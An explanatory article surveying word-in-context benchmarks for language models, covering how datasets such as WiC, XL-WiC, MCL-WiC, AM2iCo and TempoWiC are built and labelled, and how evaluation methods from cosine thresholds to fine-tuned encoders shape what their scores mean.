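# Word-in-context benchmarks: what they measure about language models' grasp of word senses, and where their scores mislead

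## What a word-in-context test asks

A word-in-context test measures whether a language model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two contexts. Each item gives the model two short texts that share a word, and the model has to answer "same" or "different". The best-known test is the English Word-in-Context dataset (WiC). Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built it from example phrases in dictionaries, and it later became one of the tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

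One WiC item pairs "air pollution" with "open a window and let in some air". The correct answer is "same", because in both phrases "air" means the gas people breathe. Another item pairs "justify the margins" with "the end justifies the means". The correct answer is "different", because the first "justify" means to align text by spacing out words and the second means to give grounds for something.

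These answers follow dictionary entries. Open English Wordnet, an open continuation of the WordNet dictionary, lists both "air" phrases under one meaning, "a mixture of gases (especially oxygen) required for breathing". WordNet's entry for "justify", reproduced in Infoplease's *Synonyms of justify*, has five meanings and lists the two "justify" phrases under different ones.

Some items are less obvious. WiC counts "land" as having different senses in "The pilot managed to land the airplane safely" and "The enemy landed several of our aircrafts", presumably because the enemy brought the planes down by force. A careful reader without the dictionary could hesitate over that pair. WiC counts "window" as having the same sense in a sentence about having time to catch thieves and one about two hours of clear weather.

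The task has a short formal statement. Each item consists of a target word w, which in WiC is always a noun or a verb, and two contexts, c₁ and c₂. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, write the correct answer y as:

y = True if sense(w, c₁) = sense(w, c₂), and False otherwise.

Most of the difficulty is in the function sense(w, c). The formula requires every use of a word to have exactly one sense, and any two senses to be either identical or different. It doesn't specify who decides how many senses a word has, and the model never sees a list of them.

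### Senses, vectors and models

A word can have several meanings through homonymy or polysemy. In homonymy, unrelated meanings happen to share a form, as with "bat" in "he swings the baseball bat" and "the bat flies". Polysemy is more common and more awkward. Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, define it as a word having distinct but related interpretations, as when "window" means an opening in a wall or a stretch of time.

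According to *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), homonymy and polysemy have almost opposite effects on understanding. A reader has to pick the right sense of a homonym such as "bat" to understand the sentence, but can often leave the sense of a polysemous word partly unspecified and still understand well enough. A same-or-different test therefore has clear answers for homonyms, but for polysemous words it requires a yes or no even though the difference in sense may be a matter of degree.

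Dictionary makers divide a word's uses into senses by compiling a sense inventory, a fixed list of each word's meanings. The standard inventory for English is WordNet, which links nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs to sets of synonyms (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Version 3.0 has 147,306 words and 117,659 such sets (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*). How finely an inventory divides a word's uses is called its sense granularity, and WordNet's divisions can be very fine. In version 3.1, the noun "star" has eight senses, including two for celestial bodies that are distinguished by whether the star is visible from Earth at night.

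Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the older task of choosing which sense from such an inventory a word has in a given sentence. Given "Sirius is the brightest star in Earth's night", a system should pick the astronomical sense of "star" rather than the celebrity sense. Formally, it picks the sense s from the list S(w) that maximises P(s | w, c), the probability of that sense given the word w and its context c. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading models scored near 95%, with the best at 95.6%, on a benchmark whose labels professional lexicographers had reviewed. Those models were given the list S(w), which a standard word-in-context test withholds.

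Interest in such tests came from a change in how models store words. Older systems such as word2vec used static embeddings, which give each word one vector (a list of numbers) whatever the sentence. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) gives five example uses of "shot", among them a flu shot, a shot of whisky and a shot at the basket. All five would share the same static embedding. A model that uses contextual embeddings computes a new vector for the word in each sentence.

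Navigli cites a finding that, in the model BERT, a single fixed vector accounts on average for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual embeddings. Not all of that variation reflects differences in meaning. Two uses of "shot" in the same sense also get different vectors, though closer together than vectors for different senses, so someone still has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as the same sense.

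BERT is an encoder model, which turns text into vectors and does not write replies. To get an answer from it, researchers either compare the two vectors for the target word or train a classifier on labelled pairs. A prompted language model, such as the large models behind chatbots, receives the two sentences and the question and writes its answer. Training on labelled pairs teaches a model how the dataset separates one sense from another, which a model prompted without examples has to infer from the wording of the question.

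The usual score is accuracy, the share of answers that match the gold labels (the answers the dataset counts as correct). As *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) notes, WiC is balanced between the two labels, so random guessing scores 50% on average, and answering "same" every time also scores 50%. On the WiC test set, which has 1,400 pairs, random guessing would score within about 2.6 points of 50% in 95% of attempts, so a score of 55% is poor but unlikely to be luck.

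### Why the format pairs a word with itself

Before WiC, researchers mostly tested word vectors against human ratings of similarity. In WordSim-353, a standard set of these ratings, people scored pairs of words without any context. "Cup" and "drink" averaged 7.25 out of 10, while "cup" and "substance" averaged 1.92. Without context, we don't know which sense of a word like "bat" the raters had in mind, so their ratings can't be used to test whether a model distinguishes between its senses.

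Huang, Socher and colleagues tried to fix this in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes* (2012) with a dataset that became known as Stanford Contextual Word Similarity. It has 2,003 word pairs, with each word shown in a sentence from Wikipedia, and ten crowd workers rated the similarity of each pair. A model's score is the Spearman correlation between its similarity ratings and the human ones, which is 1 if the model ranks the pairs exactly as people do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

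When Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados reexamined these data, they found that two raters agreed with each other at only 0.35, and that a single rater agreed with the average of the others at 0.52. Word2vec, which does not use the sentences, scored 0.65. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados treated 0.52 as the human ceiling and concluded that a model that ignores context had exceeded it.

The ceiling argument is weaker than it looks. The 0.52 measures one person's agreement with a group, while a model's score measures its agreement with the average of ten people's ratings, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. With a pairwise agreement of 0.35, the Spearman–Brown formula gives that average a reliability of about 0.84. A model that captured the raters' consensus perfectly would score around 0.9, so word2vec still had room to improve on this dataset.

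The 0.65 is also damaging because a model can do well on most of the pairs without reading either sentence. Only 241 of the 2,003 pairs, or 12%, have the same word on both sides. For the others, a model can do well by knowing that two words are generally alike. Huang and colleagues' best system, which kept several vectors per word and weighted them by context, reached 0.657. Plain word2vec scored about the same, although the two learned from different text, so the comparison is loose.

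Several early papers gave each sense of a word its own vector, saw scores rise on the Stanford data, and credited the gain to the senses. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018), in *Coming to Your Senses*, ran the control experiment that was missing. They assigned occurrences of words to "senses" at random, and scores still rose, so a model's score on this test can improve without any information about senses. They also trained vectors on OntoNotes, a corpus with hand-labelled senses, and found that separating the true senses lowered the Stanford score from 0.640 to 0.626. They argue that scores rise because splitting up a word's occurrences yields several estimates of its vector, and using several estimates reduces a bias in the similarity calculation.

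WiC addressed this by putting the same word on both sides of every pair. A static model then compares a vector with itself, so the similarity is always 1, whether the word is "air" or "justify". No threshold can separate same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs, so the model gives the same answer for every pair and scores exactly 50% on a balanced dataset.

The guarantee covers only models that process the word without its sentences, so it doesn't apply to a model that compares the sentences and ignores the word. One WiC item pairs a sentence about trash on the bed of a river with one about a glass of water kept next to a bed at night. These sentences differ in topic, and a model could detect that difference without any information about what "bed" means.

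### What a high score could mean

To answer a word-in-context question correctly through the word's meaning, a model must do three things. It must represent the two senses differently, so that its internal state for "justify the margins" differs from its state for "the end justifies the means" in a way that tracks the sense. It must also compare the two states and report the result. Finally, it must draw the boundary between senses where the dataset draws it. A failure in any of these can produce a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues sort models' errors in a similar way, and their experiments give some idea of how large each kind of error is.

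A model can represent the difference between two word senses without using it in its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a model's judgment as two steps, encoding the text in an internal state and then reading that state out as an answer. The paper cites several studies in which probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, recovered facts such as whether a statement was true more accurately than the model's own answers did. Navigli reports that probes of this type can also separate the senses of many words in BERT's vectors, though the studies cited in the paper are not about word senses. A low score from a prompted model is therefore poor evidence that the model does not represent the difference between the senses.

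Zhou and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all well behind today's leading systems, on twenty words with clearly distinct senses, such as "crane" and "bank". In both tasks, the models were given the list of senses and explained their reasoning before answering. They averaged 92.7% when choosing a word's sense in a single sentence, and 84.9% when judging whether a pair of sentences used the word in the same sense. Zhou and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the pair task adds a difficulty of its own.

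Some of the gap arises because each pair gives a model two chances to misread the word. In a further condition, the models chose a sense for each sentence separately, and a mechanical check then tested whether the two choices matched. The six models averaged 89.1% in this condition. So a little under half of the gap appears to come from having to be right twice, and the rest from making the comparison directly.

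Most of that remainder comes from one model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, which rose from 61.5% to 82.3% when it no longer had to compare the two meanings itself. The other five models gained about one point on average, and the large Llama model did slightly worse. Having to compare two meanings seems to hurt weak models but make little difference to stronger ones, at least when the senses are far apart and the list of senses is supplied.

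The test still depends on where one sense of a word ends and another begins. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "club" in two sentences, one about a sporting or social club and one about a body that takes administrative decisions. The human label is "same", since both are organised groups, but the model answered "different". It had understood both sentences but was marked wrong because it divided the word's senses more finely than the annotators did.

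Errors of this sort should fall mainly on the "same" pairs, and they do. With no list of senses and no written reasoning, the six models got 94.0% of the "different" pairs right but only 55.8% of the "same" pairs. The average accuracy of 74.9% doesn't show this imbalance. The boundary the dataset draws between senses can also raise a model's score. An encoder trained on thousands of WiC pairs could have learned how the dataset splits and merges senses, and some of its score may reflect that more than any better grasp of the words.

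## How the sentence pairs are built

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados built WiC from example sentences that dictionary makers had already sorted by sense, so a program could take each pair's gold label from the dictionary. Later datasets changed the source of the sentences, the labeling method, or both, and most of these changes introduced a new problem.

### WiC, from dictionary examples to 7,466 pairs

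WordNet supplied 23,949 examples. Wiktionary, an online dictionary written by volunteers, supplied 10,564, and VerbNet, a database of English verbs, supplied 636. The three divide words into senses differently, so Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados used BabelNet, a network that links entries across dictionaries, to match the senses in Wiktionary and VerbNet to those in WordNet.

They then formed all possible pairs of examples for each word. A pair is positive (gold label "same") if the dictionary lists both examples under one sense, and negative ("different") if it lists them under two. At this stage, they required only that the word occur in both examples. WordNet attaches its examples to a set of synonyms, so an example listed for a word may contain one of the other synonyms instead.

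In WordNet, the meanings of the noun "bed" include a piece of furniture for sleeping on and the ground under a body of water. The furniture sense has the examples "he sat on the edge of the bed" and "the room had only a bed and chair", and the water sense has "he searched for treasure on the ocean bed". The sentences in WiC's own "bed" pair, about trash in a river and a glass of water at night, are not among these examples, so they presumably come from Wiktionary. With them added, there are three furniture examples and two water examples, which can form four positive pairs and six negative ones.

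Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados filled the test and development sets first (a development set is for tuning a system before the final test). They allowed no more than three pairs per target word and used no sentence twice, so the five sentences for "bed" could have supplied at most two of those ten pairs. They set aside 1,600 pairs for testing and 800 for development, half positive and half negative. The training set came from the remaining pairs that shared no sentence with either set.

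These limits spread the test set's final 1,400 pairs over 1,184 words, so no single word can move the score much. But results can't be broken down by word, since one or two pairs are too few to show whether a model can handle "bed". The training set has no such limits and averages 4.3 pairs per word. Only 36% of the test words also occur in the training set.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados then cleaned up the pairs semi-automatically, making small repairs where they could and deleting the other faulty pairs. The faults came from dictionary entries with the wrong part of speech or a malformed example, and from incorrect links between dictionaries.

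The pruning step has the most effect on what WiC measures. WordNet gives the verb "run" more than 40 senses, and some of them, such as "move fast" and "travel rapidly", are hard to tell apart. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed every pair whose two senses were directly linked in WordNet, shared a parent concept, or belonged to the same supersense. Supersenses are the broad categories into which WordNet's editors sort its synonym sets, such as animal, food and artifact (anything people have made). WordNet has 45 of these categories, 26 of them for nouns (Debian's copy of *lexnames*).

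The rule keeps pairs that contrast "bed" as furniture with "bed" as a river bottom, because the first is an artifact and the second is a natural object. WordNet also has a sense for the foundation under a railway track, as in "the track bed had washed away". That foundation is an artifact too, so the rule removes pairs that contrast it with the furniture, although the two are easy to tell apart. The rule can also miss senses that are close. WiC still contains a "land" pair in which a pilot brings down an aircraft in one sentence and an enemy brings down aircraft in the other, so WordNet presumably puts those two senses in different categories.

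The rule must apply only to "different" pairs, because two examples of one sense always share a supersense. WiC therefore leaves out the comparison between "move fast" and "travel rapidly" rather than labelling them as the same meaning. As a result, a WiC score is weak evidence of how well a model handles the finest distinctions in WordNet. Leaving such pairs out makes the labels clearer. Human annotators reproduced 80% of the labels on the pairs that were kept and 57% on a sample of those removed.

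Clean-up and pruning reduced the test set from 1,600 pairs to 1,400 and the development set from 800 to 638. The final training set has 5,428 pairs. Nouns make up 49% of the training pairs and 59% of the test pairs.

### The price of dictionary sentences

Dictionary examples suit this purpose because they are chosen to make one sense clear and are already sorted by sense. They are also very short. "Air pollution" and "Justify the margins" are complete contexts in WiC, whereas in ordinary text the clues to a word's meaning may be spread over several sentences.

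A more serious problem is that the examples are public. Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *WiC = TSV = WSD*, looked up WiC's sentences among the examples in WordNet 3.0 and found both senses for about half of the pairs. They answered those pairs by checking whether the two senses matched, and guessed at random on the rest. This method, which involves no language understanding, scored 76.1% on the test set, while the best system they knew of scored 72.1%.

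This matters more for today's models than it did in 2021, because large language models learn from huge amounts of web text, and WordNet, Wiktionary and the gold labels for WiC's test set are all free to download. A model that had memorised which examples are listed under which sense could do the same lookup from memory. A high WiC score from a large model is therefore weaker evidence that it grasps word senses than the same score on sentences it can't have seen, though any particular model may not be doing this.

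Hauer and Kondrak also point out that WiC's labels come from WordNet's senses, so the dataset can't contain a pair on which the label and WordNet disagree. It therefore can't show whether WordNet's senses match the distinctions people make. To test that, someone has to label pairs without relying on WordNet.

### Reusing the recipe

*XL-WiC* (Raganato, Pasini and colleagues, 2020) applies the WiC procedure to twelve more languages. Its examples come from national versions of WordNet for eight of them (Bulgarian, Chinese, Croatian, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Japanese and Korean) and from Wiktionary for French, German and Italian. This is an easy way to cover many languages, but the amount of data depends on how many examples each dictionary contains. German and French together have about 151,000 of the roughly 174,000 pairs, while Estonian has 488.

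XL-WiC kept the supersense rule for the languages whose pairs came from WordNet. The rule removed, for instance, a Japanese pair for the word meaning "company", because WordNet puts both senses, an organisation created for business ventures and an institution created to conduct business, under "group". Wiktionary's entries lack the links between concepts that the rule needs, so the French, German and Italian pairs were not filtered this way. German and Danish scores from XL-WiC therefore reflect different filtering as well as different languages.

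Farsi, the twelfth language, needed another method. The Farsi WordNet has only one example for each sense, so the automatic procedure would have produced no pairs in which the word has the same sense. Raganato and colleagues had an annotator sort the examples into "same" and "different" pairs by hand, aiming for distinctions that people would find easy to interpret. People who checked the labels agreed with 97% of them. In the other six languages that were checked, a single annotator agreed with between 74% and 87%.

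*WiC-TSV* (Breit, Revenko and colleagues, 2020) keeps WiC's English sentences but pairs each one with a description of one sense instead of a second sentence. The system decides whether the target word has that sense in the sentence. The description is a definition, a hypernym (a broader term, such as "cocktail" for "Bellini"), or both. One item pairs a sentence about a Bellini retrospective in Rome with the definition of the drink, and the correct answer is "false".

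This design gives a system the meaning in question directly, while a second sentence only implies it. It also suits some practical jobs better. A company looking for mentions of Apple the technology firm needs a description of that one sense, not a list that also covers the fruit, the tree and the Beatles' media company. However, somebody has to write or find a good description. An annotator who checked the data could reject an item because, for example, its hypernym was too general to help.

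Breit and colleagues built the items by splitting WiC's noun pairs into single sentences and attaching a WordNet sense to each. For a "different" pair, they swapped the two senses, which made both items false. They then noticed that counting how often each sense appeared would reveal most of the answers, because a "same" pair produced two items with the same sense, while a "different" pair produced one item for each of two senses. They therefore kept only one item from each pair.

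About 85% of WiC-TSV comes from WiC in this way and reuses its public examples. The other 589 items are new material on cocktails, medicine and computer science, mostly from blog posts that link to Wikipedia. They appear only in the test set, to check whether a system trained on general vocabulary can handle specialist terms. They cover just 25 words, so a system that misjudges one word can lose several points on them.

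### Sentences from ordinary text

Instead of dictionary examples, a benchmark can use sentences from text that people wrote for other reasons. These sentences aren't sorted by word sense, so most of the effort goes into labelling them.

Martelli, Kalach and colleagues (2021) present the MCL-WiC dataset in *SemEval-2021 Task 2*, a competition in which research teams tested their systems on it. The dataset covers Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Russian, and adds adjectives and adverbs to WiC's nouns and verbs. Half of the sentence pairs come from United Nations documents and half from Wikipedia. Eight annotators spent about six months choosing and labelling the pairs. They used several established dictionaries, answered "same" only when both uses had the same definition, and supported their decisions with a synonym or paraphrase.

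The annotators picked natural, well-formed sentences with enough context to settle the meaning, so the sentences are not a random sample. To save time, they built two pairs around one fixed sentence for each word. For "leave", a sentence about people who "left their homelands" is paired once with a sentence about a decision "left entirely to the parties" and once with one containing "leaving no room for future improvement", and both pairs are labelled "different". If a model misinterprets the word in the fixed sentence, it can get both pairs wrong, so a test set of 1,000 pairs on 500 words is less informative than 1,000 independent pairs.

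Two annotators who labelled the same English pairs in MCL-WiC reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.968, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With balanced labels, that corresponds to agreeing on about 98% of pairs. This isn't comparable with the 80% for WiC, because MCL-WiC's annotators shared guidelines and reference books, while WiC's had no dictionary and only a brief question to go on. The MCL-WiC figure shows that trained people can apply the rules consistently, but not how often an ordinary reader would agree with the labels.

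MCL-WiC also has cross-lingual pairs, which match an English sentence with one in another language. One pair contains "solar light" and a Russian phrase that means "taking into account", which can translate "in light of". Because the two target words are different words, these pairs lack WiC's safeguard against static embeddings.

For *AM2iCo*, Liu, Ponti and colleagues (2021) paired English sentences with sentences in 14 other languages, including Basque, Georgian, Kazakh and Urdu. They used Wikipedia's links as labels, so they didn't have to pay for any. When an editor links the word "Apollo" to a page, the link records which Apollo the editor meant. Two uses are labelled "same" if they link to the same page and "different" if they don't. Wikipedia also connects pages on the same subject across languages, so Liu and colleagues could replace one sentence of an English pair with, say, a Chinese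 sentence whose link leads to the matching page.

The contexts are longer than in the dictionary sets, averaging 53.5 words compared with 17 in WiC. Wikipedia's editors don't add links to distinguish word senses, so a word like "he" can link to many different people without having many meanings, and "China" can link to separate pages for different periods of its history. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a "different" pair only if Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects a title can refer to, had separate entries for its two meanings. They also dropped pairs whose pages had a category in common. These filters serve much the same purpose as WiC's supersense rule, and they raised human accuracy from 74% to 88% for Chinese and from 76% to 94% for German.

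AM2iCo also contains adversarial items, which Liu and colleagues designed to defeat models that compare the sentences and ignore the target words. They took a "same" pair and moved the target in one sentence to a related word nearby. In one pair about spaceflight, the target was originally "Apollo" in both the English and Chinese sentences. They moved the Chinese target to "NASA", which changed the correct answer to "different" without changing either sentence.

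These adversarial items make up about a quarter of the dataset. All of them are labelled "different", as are half of all pairs, so they must account for roughly half of the "different" pairs. They block one shortcut but also change the task, because telling Apollo from NASA requires knowing that two names stand for two things, not separating two senses of one word. Overall accuracy mixes both abilities, so the separate results that Liu and colleagues give for adversarial and other items in five of the languages are more useful.

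*TempoWiC* (Loureiro, 2022) looks for words whose meaning was shifting by measuring which words were suddenly trending in 100 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. Each pair for a trending word has one tweet from the day its use peaked and one from exactly a year earlier, which avoids confusing a new meaning with a seasonal topic. For example, "folklore" had its usual meaning in August 2019, but a year later people were tweeting about CDs with that title.

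Annotators first looked at ten pairs for each of 210 words, and only words whose meaning shifted in more than three of the ten were kept. Three annotators then judged each pair in a larger set of about 100 per word, and the majority decided the label. The final set has 3,297 pairs for 34 words. The first screening seems to have been unreliable. "Teargas" passed it, yet only 3% of its pairs were finally labeled "different", and a word with a true rate of 3% would pass such a screening less than once in a thousand tries. The annotators may have used a looser standard in the first round.

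Real tweets are hard to label. Trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.446, even after Loureiro had dropped the words with the worst agreement. If the labels are split as they are in the test set, this means two annotators agreed on about three pairs in four. Agreement was much lower for "epicenter" and "pyre" than for "delta" or "monet", which had taken on meanings that were easy to recognise.

In *SenWiCh*, Goworek, Karlcut and colleagues (2025) addressed a different obstacle: rare senses are hard to find in ordinary text. They covered ten languages, namely Azerbaijani, Kannada, Korean, Marathi, Polish, Punjabi, Swahili, Telugu, Urdu and Vietnamese. The Kannada word *mata* usually means "opinion" and means "religion" in only 4% of its uses, so an annotator reading random sentences that contain it would go through 25 on average to find one with the "religion" sense.

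To speed this up, Goworek and colleagues plotted the word's contextual embeddings on a two-dimensional map, where similar uses tend to cluster. Native speakers clicked on points to read the sentences and assign them to senses. With the map, 36% of the sentences selected for the "religion" sense of *mata* were correct, so an annotator needed about three tries to find one instead of 25. For most of the Kannada words, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet first suggested labels, annotators chose sentences from its suggestions, and a separate reviewer checked them.

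Using models to help select sentences could bias the test. Goworek and colleagues later tested XLM-R, one of the encoder models used to help select sentences for several languages. If annotators tended to choose sentences that XLM-R already separated well, the test would be easier for it than a random sample. The annotators prioritized widely scattered points, which should reduce the problem, but the size of any remaining effect is unknown.

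The number of pairs in these sets is also misleading. Goworek and colleagues matched each sentence with up to 16 others, which turned 30,890 sentences into about 230,600 pairs. Their Vietnamese test set has 1,397 pairs, almost exactly as many as the WiC test set, which covers 1,184 words. But the Vietnamese pairs cover only four words, so a Vietnamese score mostly shows how a model handles those four.

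The table compares the seven datasets. The figures in its last column come from different procedures, so they don't rank the datasets by quality.

| Dataset | Source of sentences | Pairs or items | Languages | Labelling method | Human accuracy or agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WiC, by Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados | WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet examples | 7,466 | English | Dictionary senses, pruned | Accuracy 80%, agreement 80% |
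| XL-WiC, by Raganato and colleagues | WordNet and Wiktionary examples | About 174,000 | 12 | Dictionary senses, pruned only for the WordNet languages; by hand for Farsi | Accuracy 74% to 97% in seven languages |
| WiC-TSV, by Breit and colleagues | WiC's nouns, web text | 3,832 | English | WordNet senses, Wikipedia links, some by hand | Accuracy 85.3%, agreement 84% |
| MCL-WiC, by Martelli and colleagues | UN documents, Wikipedia | 22,000 | 5 | Annotators with dictionaries | Kappa 0.91 to 0.968 |
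| AM2iCo, by Liu and colleagues | Wikipedia | About 156,000 | English with 14 others | Wikipedia links, filtered | Accuracy 90.6%, agreement 88.4% |
| TempoWiC, by Loureiro | Tweets a year apart | 3,297 | English | Majority of three annotators | Kappa 0.446 |
| SenWiCh, by Goworek and colleagues | Text collections in each language | About 230,600 | 10 | Native speakers, with models helping to select sentences | None reported |

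### Balanced labels and ordinary text

Six of these datasets have equal or nearly equal numbers of the two labels, which makes accuracy easy to read.

TempoWiC is the exception. All its pairs for "delta" are labelled "different", as are 63% of the pairs in the full test set. Always answering "different" would therefore give 63% accuracy, so Loureiro relies on macro-F1, which measures performance on each label separately and averages the two results. The constant answer gets only 38.8% macro-F1. These proportions don't match ordinary text either, since the words were chosen because their meaning seemed to be shifting.

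In ordinary text, one sense of a word often dominates. If 96% of the uses of *mata* mean "opinion" and 4% mean "religion", two uses picked at random have the same meaning about 92% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). A model that always answered "same" would then be right for about 92% of pairs without understanding the word.

The imbalance also affects how far a user can trust a good model. A model that gets 90% of "same" pairs and 90% of "different" pairs right scores 90% on a balanced test. In 100 random pairs of *mata*, it would correctly label about 7 pairs "different" and wrongly give that label to about 9 "same" pairs, so more than half of its "different" answers would be wrong. Anyone who plans to use such a model to find unusual senses in a text collection also needs to test it on pairs in their natural proportions.

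## Getting a same-or-different answer from a model

A dataset provides usage pairs and gold labels but doesn't specify how to get an answer from a model, and the method can affect the score as much as the choice of model. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Capability to Identify Lexical Semantic Equivalence*, Hayashi (2025) tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on WiC's test set. The model scored 66.1% when asked whether the meanings were "the same", but 50.0%, no better than guessing, when asked whether they were "distinct".

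Depending on the procedure, a score can reflect how much information about word senses a model's vectors contain, how well the model learns from labelled pairs, or its tendency to output "same". Most procedures measure some mixture of these.

### Comparing two vectors

The simplest procedure for an encoder leaves the model unchanged. The tester runs each sentence through it separately and takes the contextual embedding of the target word, averaging the vectors of the pieces if the model's vocabulary splits that word. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had to average vectors this way for about 22% of WiC's test pairs when they tested BERT.

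The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

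The smaller version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers, but made-up vectors of three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives "air" the vector (2, 1, 2) in "air pollution" and (2, 2, 1) in "let in some air". Multiplying the numbers in matching positions gives 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. Both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. Suppose "justify" gets (2, 1, 2) in "justify the margins" and (−1, 2, 2) in "the end justifies the means". The products add up to 4 and both lengths are again 3, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44.

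To turn these numbers into answers, the tester needs a threshold above which a pair counts as "same". A round number such as 0.5 usually won't work, because a model's vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which can make even randomly chosen words look very similar. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe this known problem, called anisotropy, in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. The tester therefore tries many thresholds on the development set and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tried them in steps of 0.02.

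Suppose the development set has three "same" pairs, with similarities of 0.89, 0.81 and 0.74, and three "different" pairs, with 0.78, 0.55 and 0.44. Thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80 each get five of the six right, but the lower one labels four pairs "same" and the higher one only two. Accuracy on balanced data therefore gives no reason to prefer either threshold, although they would behave very differently on ordinary text, where the word has the same meaning in most pairs.

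Since the tester learns only one number from the labels, a good score is fairly direct evidence that the model's vectors already contained information related to the answer. A poor score is harder to interpret because cosine similarity uses all 768 numbers, many of which may reflect the word's grammatical role or the topic of the sentence. If only a few reflect the word's sense, the rest can outweigh them.

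### Training a small classifier on the vectors

A classifier can learn which of those numbers matter. The tester still leaves the encoder unchanged, but uses labelled pairs to train a small network that takes the two vectors as input and outputs "same" or "different".

Feng and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the vectors to the network: the cosine similarity alone, the absolute difference between each pair of matching numbers, and the two vectors joined end to end. For the made-up "justify" vectors, the differences are (3, 1, 0), and the joined version is (2, 1, 2, −1, 2, 2). A network can learn from the differences that a gap in the first position signals a change of sense and a gap in the second does not, but with the joined version it first has to learn to compare the matching positions.

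A classifier should do at least as well as a threshold, because it has more information to work with. In 2019 it did worse. For the smaller version of BERT, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados reported 63.6% with a threshold and 60.2% with a network of 100 hidden units. For the larger version they reported 63.8% and 57.4%. (Versions of their paper differ slightly in these figures.)

They suspected that the network had too little training data, and its size supports this. Joining two vectors from the larger BERT gives 2,048 inputs, so a network with 100 hidden units has more than 200,000 weights to learn from 5,428 pairs. The larger BERT also did worse than the smaller one with the network, but not with the threshold. The 57.4% is therefore better explained by the classifier than by the larger BERT's vectors containing less information about word senses.

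A flexible classifier can also cause the opposite error, because it can learn things that have little to do with the encoder's grasp of context. Feng and colleagues checked for this by training their classifiers on random labels and by giving the models each word without its sentence. If a classifier does nearly as well under those conditions, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the contextual embeddings.

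### Training the encoder on the joined pair

Fine-tuning also changes the encoder itself. The BERT baseline in *SuperGLUE* (2019) takes the two sentences as one input, with a separator between them, so BERT's representation of each word can draw on both sentences. A simple classifier predicts the label from a summary vector for the whole input and the vector of the marked target word. Training adjusts the weights of both the classifier and BERT to reduce errors.

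A cross-encoder is a model that processes both sentences together. It can compare them in detail, while a cosine threshold uses only two finished vectors. But its answer may change if the sentences swap places, which can't happen with cosine similarity. In *XL-LEXEME*, Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues (2023) trained a cross-encoder as a point of comparison and added a copy of each training pair with the order reversed. A tester can also run the pairs through a finished model in both orders and count how many answers change.

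A fine-tuned model's score measures how well the model can learn to reproduce this dataset's labels from several thousand examples. The larger BERT has 340 million adjustable weights, and after training there is no simple way to separate what it learned from the WiC pairs, including where the dataset divides senses, from what it had learned before.

### A two-branch encoder

A cross-encoder never produces a separate vector for each use of a word, so it must process every new pair from scratch. Comparing each of 200 sentences with each of another 200 takes 40,000 runs of the model. Cassotti and colleagues' main model, XL-LEXEME, encodes each sentence once, so the same job takes 400 runs and 40,000 quick vector comparisons. This makes it practical for measuring how a word's meaning has changed between two large collections of text.

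XL-LEXEME is a bi-encoder, which means it encodes the two sentences separately, using the same weights for both. It is built on the large version of XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. Markers before and after the target word identify it as the word to focus on. The model adds up the output vectors for all the word pieces in each sentence, then computes the cosine distance δ (one minus the cosine similarity) between the two sums.

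Training pulls "same" pairs together and pushes "different" pairs apart by minimising a contrastive loss:

ℓ = ½ [ y · δ² + (1 − y) · max(0, m − δ)² ]

Here y is 1 for a "same" pair and 0 for a "different" pair, and m is a margin, which Cassotti and colleagues set to 0.5. The first term applies only to "same" pairs and shrinks as the vectors move closer. The second term applies only to "different" pairs and is zero once the distance reaches 0.5.

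The made-up "justify" vectors are 0.56 apart, which is far enough that they add nothing to the loss. If they were 0.3 apart, they would add 0.02, and training would push them apart. A "same" pair at that distance would add 0.045, and training would pull it together.

The resulting vector represents the whole marked sentence, because the sum includes every word. The model has to learn from the training pairs to give weight to the target word and ignore differences in topic, and the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

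Cassotti and colleagues trained XL-LEXEME on the training sets of XL-WiC, MCL-WiC and AM2iCo and on a random 75% of their development sets. They used the other 25% to choose the training settings. Any test of the released model on those development sets therefore uses pairs that were already used to train it or choose its settings.

This kind of training makes the sense information much easier to detect with cosine similarity. *Predicting Median, Disagreement and Noise Label in Ordinal Word-in-Context Data* (Choppa, Roth and Schlechtweg, 2025) describes predicting human ratings of usage pairs on a four-point scale. The predictions were scored with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Cosine thresholds reached 0.58 with XL-LEXEME's vectors but only 0.12 with plain XLM-R's.

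Choppa and colleagues also trained a small network on XL-LEXEME's vectors, and the network's best result was 0.42. The threshold again did better, as it had with BERT in 2019. But here it had an advantage, because XL-LEXEME's training had already arranged the vectors so that the distance between them indicates whether a word has the same sense in both uses.

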